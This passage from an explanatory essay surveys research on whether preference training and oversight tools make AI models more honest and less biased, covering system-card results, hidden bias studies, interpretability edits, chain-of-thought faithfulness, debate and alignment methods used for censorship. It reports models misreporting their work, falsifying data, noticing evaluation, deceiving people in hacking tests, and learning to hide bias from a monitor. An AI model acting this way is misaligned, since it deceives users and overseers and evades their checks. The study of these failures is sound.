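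The most likely explanation is that the judges rewarded different things. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about what the model knows. Li and colleagues note that public preference datasets usually have no explicit focus on trustworthiness, so a confident wrong answer could easily win a comparison. Model size and test format may also have mattered. But the repaired experiment by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also suggests that the difference lay in what was rewarded, because accuracy rose during training once the scoring model could see the story each question was about.

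Recent models seem more honest than their predecessors, though most of the figures come from the developers themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's flagship model, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In conversations where users had complained of factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI attributes the gains to improvements at every stage of training, from the mix of text used in initial training to the grading in reinforcement learning, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

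OpenAI also let outsiders test Astra, and their results are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave it a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of all samples. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for that reason and partly because it had only three days.

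The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges. The model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and its methods included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Preference training is less likely to correct this kind of dishonesty than misreporting work to a user, because the judges represent the user and seldom the people a model deals with on the user's behalf.

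The evidence suggests that training on human preferences makes models more truthful when the judges value accuracy and can check it, but can make them less truthful when the judges reward answers that merely sound good.

### Toxicity

InstructGPT wrote fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 only when it was told to be respectful. Without that instruction the two were about equally toxic, and when Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions. This lets a responsible operator reduce toxic text with one line of instruction, but it also helps an operator who wants to produce toxic text.

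In Li and colleagues' experiment, toxicity rose slightly when the models imitated the preferred answers and fell again during preference learning, with no clear net effect. They traced this to the dataset, in which an automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the preferred answers therefore taught the models some toxic language, and comparing preferred with rejected answers taught them to use less of it.

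Developers now train models specifically to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that, without the product's extra filters, Astra did at least as well as Sol in every category of a test built from difficult real conversations. Astra scored lower than Sol on hateful content in requests that combine text and images, but the difference was not statistically significant. So it seems that developers can reduce toxicity when they target it directly. In both experiments, general preference training alone did little except give the operator more control over toxicity.

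### Open bias

Ouyang and colleagues tested bias with pairs of sentences, such as one that fits a stereotype and one that does not, and measured how strongly a model favoured either sentence over the other. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure. It scored as more biased when told to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it had become more certain of its answers, whether or not they were stereotypical.

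Li and colleagues found a 150% rise, which looks much worse but may reflect agreeableness more than prejudice. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups of people. The share of "yes" answers rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8, mostly during the imitation step. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the cause, since training had made the models more inclined to agree with users.

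Li and colleagues' test of moral judgement supports this reading. They described 983 immoral actions and asked the models whether each was against human morality, so the right answer was always "yes". The share of wrong "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with one algorithm and to 40.3% with the other, which they report as an improvement in ethics. But a model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would also do better on this test and worse on the one about stereotypes. Adding an equal number of harmless actions would have shown whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

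Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, but that prediction has not held up well for open bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, how far they agreed with racial stereotypes. After alignment training, the model with 8 billion parameters gave biased answers in 61.1% of cases, while the one with 70 billion did so in 8.1%. Before that training, the larger model's rate was 49.6%. Modern training can evidently teach a large model not to endorse a stereotype when asked directly.

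### Hidden bias

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked, from implicit bias, which shows up in quick associations and in how people treat others. Someone may sincerely support equal opportunity and still keep hiring people who look like him. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang et al., 2024) looked for the same gap in eight models that had gone through preference training, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

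GPT-4 did almost perfectly on the usual tests for bias. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions that the information given doesn't answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. A biased model will guess according to a stereotype. GPT-4 correctly replied that it did not have enough information 98% of the time.

Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write either "black" or "white" after each. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. To score an answer, they add the share of words paired with "white" that are pleasant to the share paired with "black" that are unpleasant, then subtract 1. This answer scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum, while random pairing would score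 about 0.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then had to say which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It was more likely to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate. Across the eight models, the researchers found significant biases in 19 of 21 stereotypes, both in the word task and in the decisions, although the decisions were less biased. Contrary to the expected bias, the models tended to favour gay candidates. Because all eight models had already had preference training, the experiment could not show whether that training had reduced the hidden bias, increased it or left it unchanged.

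Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, came closer to a before-and-after comparison. They gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was probably like. In one setting the texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Neither the texts nor the questions mentioned race. GPT-4 most strongly associated African Americans with words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when asked about them directly, but it most strongly associated people who wrote in the dialect with words such as "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant".

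The dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. On average, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. Among defendants guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides cases on such evidence, but firms do use AI to screen job applications, and an applicant's writing can reveal their dialect.

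To test how preference training affects this prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had received such training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from about −0.2 to 1.0. The average for the covert ones went from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is close to what the formula predicts if judges penalise racist statements but don't notice dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues similarly suggest that people know about overt racism and remove it, while few know to look for the covert kind. They sometimes go further and say that the training teaches models to hide their racism, but their results show only that the overt stereotypes improved and the covert ones did not. The two models may also differ in ways other than preference training.

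Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after its alignment training. They wrote pairs of prompts that were alike in length and content. One version asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet", and the other asked it to match the words. Training nearly eliminated the open bias measured by the first version, but it made hidden bias worse. In the matching task, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative qualities rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

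Sun and colleagues base their explanation on the double meaning of "black" and "white". They copied an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's internal activity for these words into a new prompt, which asked whether the word referred to race or colour. Activity from the matching task pushed the trained model's answer towards colour and the untrained model's slightly towards race. They think that the safeguards against racist answers are triggered only if the model represents race, and that training had made it less likely to do so when the context was ambiguous.

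They tested this by fine-tuning the small model on 431 examples. Each prompt used "black" and "white" ambiguously, and the paired answer treated them as races. When they adjusted only the model's earlier layers, biased matches fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, agreement with open stereotypes fell from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ questions about race fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. However, the model failed to answer more often, in 3.7% of cases instead of 0.7%. Many methods of reducing bias try to make a model forget the sensitive concept, but this one worked by training the model to recognize race.

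However, the paper's subtitle, *Alignment Increases Implicit Bias by Reducing Awareness of Race*, is broader than the result. A model that interprets "black" as a colour may link it with revolvers simply because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. When they replaced the colours with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model made the biased match in only 38.5% of cases, fewer than chance would produce. They also studied only one family of models. Their experiment is good evidence that training can stop a model from recognising race, but the job recommendations and the dialect trials are closer to the harm people suffer.

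### Have newer methods fixed these failures?

None of these experiments on hidden bias used a model released after 2024. A defender of alignment work can reply that developers now rely less on raw approval and train models to apply written principles. OpenAI teaches its models a document called the Model Spec through a large and varied set of worked examples. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it trains its models to have character traits that keep them even-handed in political discussions. A judge who follows a written rule against endorsing stereotypes has no reason to reward a model for agreeing with a prejudiced user, so such rules could well prevent the kind of failure Li and colleagues found.

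Hidden bias is harder to address because a rule helps only if the model, or whoever grades it, notices that the rule applies. The Llama model that read "black" as a colour would have had no reason to consult a principle about race. A grader who reads one job recommendation at a time won't see a pattern either, however good the rule is. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of the field, describes research on reducing implicit bias as still limited. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that methods for removing explicit bias may not affect implicit associations.

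Developers' own reports don't settle the question. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says that these models perform similarly to earlier ones on bias and integrity. Another Anthropic system card from the same month lists the bias benchmark BBQ under that heading, along with tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. GPT-4 scored 98% on BBQ while recommending Black candidates for secretarial jobs, so a high score in 2026 would not show whether a model has the same hidden bias.

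The even-handedness test measures something else again, namely whether a model treats opposing political views with equal care. Fortune (2025) reports the scores that Anthropic gave to its own model and its competitors':

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

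Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the grader. As a check, it had GPT-5 also grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes accepted polite answers as even-handed when they did not do what the user had asked. Capable graders can therefore disagree, as people do, about what counts as equal treatment.

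The test's grader looks at answers in pairs, which would also be useful against hidden bias. A developer could give the model two job applications that differ only in dialect and lower the score whenever its recommendations differ. The judges would no longer rate biased and unbiased answers equally, so training could correct the bias. But this would be work on bias that uses a technique from alignment, and it would help only if someone thought to include the dialect.

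Training on human preferences seems to reduce bias in what models say about groups of people, but not in how they treat those groups. An employer who wants to rank applicants with a 2026 model would learn more from running a dialect test on it than from its BBQ score.

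## Can tools built to oversee AI systems find bias and false claims?

People who judge a model only by its answers can miss bias, and they could also miss a dangerous plan. Researchers who fear loss of control have therefore looked for evidence beyond the answers. Some study the calculations inside a model, some read the reasoning it writes before answering, and some have two models argue in front of a judge. Researchers have also tried all three methods on bias or false claims.

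### Editing a model's internal representations

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists, much as north-east is a direction on a map. Features such as the "toxic persona" are directions of this kind, and researchers can strengthen them, weaken them or switch them off.

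Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features to repair a biased classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They trained it to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore get every training example right from gender alone. The researchers identified the 67 features that most affected its answers, looked at the texts in which each was active, and judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women. They switched those 55 off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

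| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Right profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair made the classifier much more accurate. It also didn't need any examples of male nurses or female professors, which is why the method interests people who worry about loss of control. Marks and colleagues point out that supervisors' approval and good behaviour may coincide throughout a model's training, just as gender and profession did here. If someone could find and remove the features that steer a model towards approval, they might not need examples in which approval and good behaviour differ.

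However, the test was too easy to support that hope. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique of the method (SHIFT) as tested on the set of biographies (Bias in Bios), reports that deleting words such as "she" and "Mr" before training gave an accuracy of 93.7%. A commenter agreed, but added that looking at features can reveal a false clue nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires already knowing which words to delete. The critique's author knew of no attempt to use such methods to separate sycophancy from correctness in the models that score answers. The test also used a research model with 70 million parameters, 1/2,500 as many as GPT-3. Unlike gender in a biography, a plan to deceive might leave no obvious traces.

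Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested a related method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, by strengthening or weakening 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time. Strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score on BBQ by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%. But strengthening a feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature active in anti-abortion texts changed the model's answers on immigration more than a feature about immigration did. Evidently, the texts in which a feature is active don't reliably show how changing it will affect the model's answers.

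Moderate steering left the model's general knowledge roughly intact, but stronger steering made it much less accurate and sometimes unusable. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports larger side effects from steering a small model, Phi-3 Mini, towards refusing harmful requests. The model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on factual recall and reasoning. In a few preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that written instructions were about as precise as steering, and it recommended careful evaluation before deploying a steered model. The bias scores came from BBQ, which mostly misses hidden bias.

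### Hiring decisions in realistic conditions

Marks, who led the experiment with the biographies, also tested interpretability on hiring decisions, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, usually the name. They asked the models whether to invite the applicant to an interview and told them not to discriminate. In simple tests, where the models received little information about the job, the instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias.

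The instructions stopped working once Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the firm's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Telling a model to accept only the top 10% of candidates could have the same effect. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also affected.

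Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. For each attribute, they averaged a model's internal activity over texts about each group and took the difference between the averages as the direction of the attribute. They then replaced each list of numbers v inside the model with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u is the direction (with length 1), v·u measures how far v points that way, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose that applicants with typically Black names average 3 along the direction for race, and applicants with typically white names average 1. The edit sets everyone to 2 and leaves the rest of the list as it was. (The numbers are inventions.)

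In the four open models tested, the edit usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It worked on real CVs, although the directions came from simple artificial examples. It even worked when the only hint of race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, which remains on a CV after an employer removes the name. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in three of the models and by 3.7 in the smallest.

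The experiment involved no real job applicants, and its test materials usually lacked a detailed job description. Editing a model's internal activity also requires access to its parameters, which the developers of most commercial models do not give their customers. An employer using such a model would see its hiring decisions but could not make the edit, although the developer could. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that written instructions are one of the few remedies available to these employers.

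The bias in favour of Black applicants may seem surprising, since GPT-4 had tended to recommend them for secretarial work. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models with more than 24,000 paired job postings per model, found that the direction of the bias has changed over time. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. The 2026 finding is encouraging, but Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to repeat the test with an employer's own instructions before relying on it. An advantage of the edit is that it removes the difference between the groups whichever one the model prefers.

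Success with race and gender is weak evidence that the same tools would catch a deceptive model. Karvonen and Marks could find the direction for race because they had texts that clearly belonged to one group or the other. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have comparable examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that researchers have trained to lie to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a response to the name, much as a dog learns that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A detector that catches this model could still miss one that lies because of what it expects people to believe.

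### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Reading it requires no access to a model's parameters and doesn't change its answers. But it helps only if the text includes whatever influenced the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's stated reasoning may not reveal what influenced its answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, they added text suggesting a particular answer to a question. Models often gave that answer, and their reasoning did not mention the suggestion. Stereotypes can also influence answers without being mentioned. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a question about which of two people was acting calmly and reasonably. The people's genders affected the answers of both Claude and GPT-3.5,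 in opposite directions, but neither model's explanations ever gave gender as a reason.

Karvonen and Marks looked for such omissions in Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. They examined 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's race or gender changed the model's decision. Neither race nor gender appeared as a factor in the model's written reasoning for any of these CVs.

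Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, so nobody has to guess in advance which bias to look for. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in only one attribute, and the model under test decides on both. The attribute counts as a hidden influence if it changes decisions in one direction more often than chance would and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues call any such influence a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

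They tested seven models, most of them commercial, on simulated hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with typically Black names, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without mentioning it. They also found influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as the formality of a loan application. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its explanation for rejecting one applicant was a high ratio of debt to income, and its explanation for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one explanation would have found it reasonable.

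Grok 4.1 Fast was more open than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok's decisions were biased too, and it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant. An overseer can use these mentions to decide what to check, but still needs a paired test to find out whether the background affected the decision.

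Written reasoning looks more useful in experiments with deliberate hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. Reading only the answers would therefore have missed about two thirds of the influences, compared with about one in eight when reading the thinking text. Written reasoning may have been less useful in the hiring experiments because a name can tip a close decision without any explicit step, whereas a hint is a conspicuous sentence that the model has to deal with.

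Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is not a good substitute for reading its thinking. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' thinking text, which reliably changed their answers. When asked what had influenced their answers, the models seldom mentioned the inserted sentences, and almost never did when those sentences were blatantly misaligned.

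However, reading a model's reasoning does catch some bias. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found that stereotypes appear significantly more often in the reasoning behind wrong BBQ answers than behind right ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be true when an explanation leaves out only a minor reason. But if a loan applicant would have been approved with a different religion, an explanation that leaves out religion hides the bias.

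### Why hidden bias matters for hidden plans

An overseer that approves an agent's actions whenever the agent's reasoning looks harmless will miss any deciding factor the reasoning leaves out, whether that factor is an applicant's religion or an intention to disable the monitoring software. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything on purpose. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same point about oversight in general, so their results should also worry people with no particular interest in fair lending.

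However, a harmful plan may be harder to leave out of written reasoning than a bias. A model can reject a CV in a single step and then give a plausible reason, but it would probably struggle to break into a company's servers without working through the steps in writing. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may reflect a model's decisions better on demanding tasks than on screening CVs. So the failures with bias don't show that reading a hacking agent's reasoning is useless. This argument will weaken as models become able to do more without writing it down.

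In other ways, bias is easier to find than a harmful plan. An auditor can run the same loan application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's religion, and count the approvals. A harmful plan might appear only once, and the auditor would have to guess which circumstance to change to bring it out. Also, nothing in these experiments rewarded the models for keeping their biases out of the reasoning.

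Farquhar and colleagues did create such a reward in a 2025 experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss. They trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to avoid the penalty by describing applicants of the disfavoured nationalities in more critical language. Smith and colleagues think this was probably a learned reflex and not a plan. Either way, the penalty hid the bias without removing it, so a developer who uses written reasoning to find faults should be careful about also training the model in ways that could teach it to hide signs of those faults.

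### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, human or AI, decides who is right. Nobody needs to understand how either model reached its answer. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one when the opponent is looking for its weak points.

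*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate between AI systems on contested health claims. Half of the 68 participants, all in the United States, accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of it. They judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave a first opinion, questioned the AI systems over three rounds and then decided. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. GPT-4o played all the debaters and advisers, and it could cite relevant sources. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the questioning.

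| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues report a 10-point advantage for debate, based on the difference between final scores. The judges in the debates started out slightly more accurate, so the difference in improvement is closer to 8 points. Among sceptics, the advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance.

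How impressive this result is depends on what debate is compared with. The detailed results imply that judges ended up right in about 84% of consultancy sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that argued for the truth about 70% of the time would have done as well as debate. Many people would probably do better to ask a good chatbot for a straight answer. Debate is more useful as protection against an adviser that may be misleading people. When judges were right at first and a lone adviser argued against them, about half ended up wrong.

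Rahman and colleagues used only AI judges for the climate claims, but both human and AI judges for the health claims. On the health claims, AI judges instructed to imitate the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy, which was higher than the humans' accuracy. Accurate AI judges would matter a great deal in practice, because a session took about 11 minutes and people could never judge more than a tiny share of the claims that chatbots make. Debate doesn't change the model's other abilities, but it takes time.

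A larger experiment gives less reason to trust AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two answers, while a single adviser did not help. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

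Debate may also be bad at exposing falsehoods that the models believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes an effect that favors the truth if those beliefs are true. But two copies of the same model share their mistakes, and if both have absorbed a popular myth from the internet, the copy arguing for the myth may have the advantage.

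Neither experiment put debate into a product. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes using it in training instead, to give truthful answers better scores. This would address the weakness that makes preference training reward misleading answers. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, but also work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

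Of the three methods, debate connects present harms and control most closely, because in both cases someone has to resist a persuasive argument for something false. But the debaters in these experiments had assigned roles, and their advantage over the judges was modest compared with the one that worries safety researchers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Engels and colleagues' 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

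## When does better control make manipulation and misinformation worse?

The overseers in the experiments on bias, reasoning and debate wanted fair decisions and true answers, but some operators want to mislead or manipulate people. A government may want its citizens to believe something false, and a company may want to keep lonely customers talking. A model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to these operators too. This is the main argument against expecting control work to reduce manipulation and misinformation in general.

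### From a dilemma to a tradeoff

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts with the dilemma that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) seems to replace one catastrophe with another. AGI here means future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take control away from humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would do what certain people want, and those people could use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps by manipulating whole populations into accepting them as leaders. They couldn't do this with a misaligned AGI, since it would not reliably carry out their plans.

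Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take both dangers seriously but deny that alignment leads to misuse by definition. Every aligned system has an alignment target, the group of people whose goals it pursues. It follows from the definition only that people outside this group are at risk, and if the group included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be outside it. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to reliably help people misuse it. They therefore see a tradeoff that depends on context. Other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk of a takeover and raises the risk of misuse, but the size of each effect depends on the technique and on who can use it.

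It also depends on whether a system's goals change when people change their minds. Under static alignment, the system keeps the goals people had when it was aligned with them. Under dynamic alignment, its goals change as theirs do. Imagine a ministry that runs a chatbot to give voters impartial information, until a new minister wants it to favour the ruling party. A statically aligned chatbot would remain impartial, while a dynamically aligned one would start favouring the party. But if the ministry had made a mistake in its original instructions, only the dynamically aligned chatbot would accept the correction. Dynamic alignment therefore gives more protection against loss of control but less against a bad minister. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind today's methods produce. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, and training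 it on a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment.

### Which techniques would help a manipulator?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask how particular techniques affect the risk of catastrophic misuse. They focus on AGI but think the same tradeoff may exist in a milder form for current systems.

| Technique | What it is for | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, including training on written principles | Making a model helpful, honest and harmless | Increases it, although the training in harmlessness works against this |
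| Representation engineering | Strengthening or weakening concepts such as honesty inside a model | Increases it, because the method can also make a model dishonest |
| Corrigibility | Keeping a system open to correction from outside | Increases it, because people who can correct a system can also redirect it |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct way of increasing it, and may prevent some misuse by users |

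Developers also use preference training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and users exploit the conflict with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. A small amount of further training can also cheaply undo a model's earlier safety training. The Anthropic researchers who introduced training on written principles acknowledged in 2022 that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

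Representation engineering includes edits like the one Karvonen and Marks used to stop models from considering race in hiring. An employer who wanted to discriminate could probably adapt the edit to widen the gap between groups. But such tools mostly empower the operator, because only developers and others with a copy of the model's parameters can edit its concepts, whereas anyone who can use a chatbot can try a jailbreak.

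These verdicts rest on reasoning about how people could use each technique, since nobody has measured how much any technique adds to the risk of a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter necessarily speculative. Evidence about censorship and manipulation by today's systems is more direct.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn their fellow alignment researchers that they are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". A developer who can train a model not to explain how to build a bomb can use the same method to stop it from discussing a massacre. Because societies disagree about the limits of free speech, Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for clear cases, in which an operator violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see what has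 happened.

Operators can intervene at three stages. They can filter the text a model first learns from, which takes enormous resources but changes what the model knows. They can retrain a finished model with selected preferences or written guidelines, which takes fewer resources but is easier to undo. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add hidden instructions or an output filter, either of which they can change within minutes.

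Ball and Hackemann find examples of all three in China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". According to press reports they cite, Chinese companies remove problematic material before training and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged it.

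Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models withhold information when users write in simplified Chinese, because much of the available text in that script has passed through state censorship. Better control might help Western developers remove this harmful side effect of the Chinese government's deliberate censorship.

Much of this evidence is second-hand, but it comes from several independent observers and leaves little doubt that governments use alignment methods for censorship. The amount of censorship these methods add is harder to estimate. A government can ban foreign models, as China has done, and China already controlled newspapers and search engines. Without a way to make chatbots obey the censor, it might have allowed none. Its citizens would then have had one fewer censored source of information, but they would also have lost a useful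 tool. With alignment methods, the government can instead offer a chatbot that helps with homework but won't discuss Tiananmen Square.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They point out that poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, and that failures will become more dangerous as systems act more independently.

### Grok and its hidden instructions

A private owner can also change what a chatbot tells the public. Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok. Ball and Hackemann recount that Musk publicly announced he would "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that Grok's tone soon changed. In 2025, Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The shifts apparently came from changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator places before every conversation.

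Ball and Hackemann regard this as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's political agenda. xAI said publicly that the South Africa episode happened because someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. If so, the company did not intend the harm, and stricter rules about who may edit the prompt could have prevented it. Such rules would not have helped if Ball and Hackemann are right, because the owner could have approved the change. On either account, someone with access changed what a widely used chatbot said about a political question without retraining it.

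Another instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to make antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler. Whoever wrote the instruction probably wanted Grok to be blunter. A more controllable model might have become blunter without praising Hitler. That would have been an improvement, but it would also have made the political steering harder to notice, because the praise of Hitler made the change obvious.

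### Political persuasion

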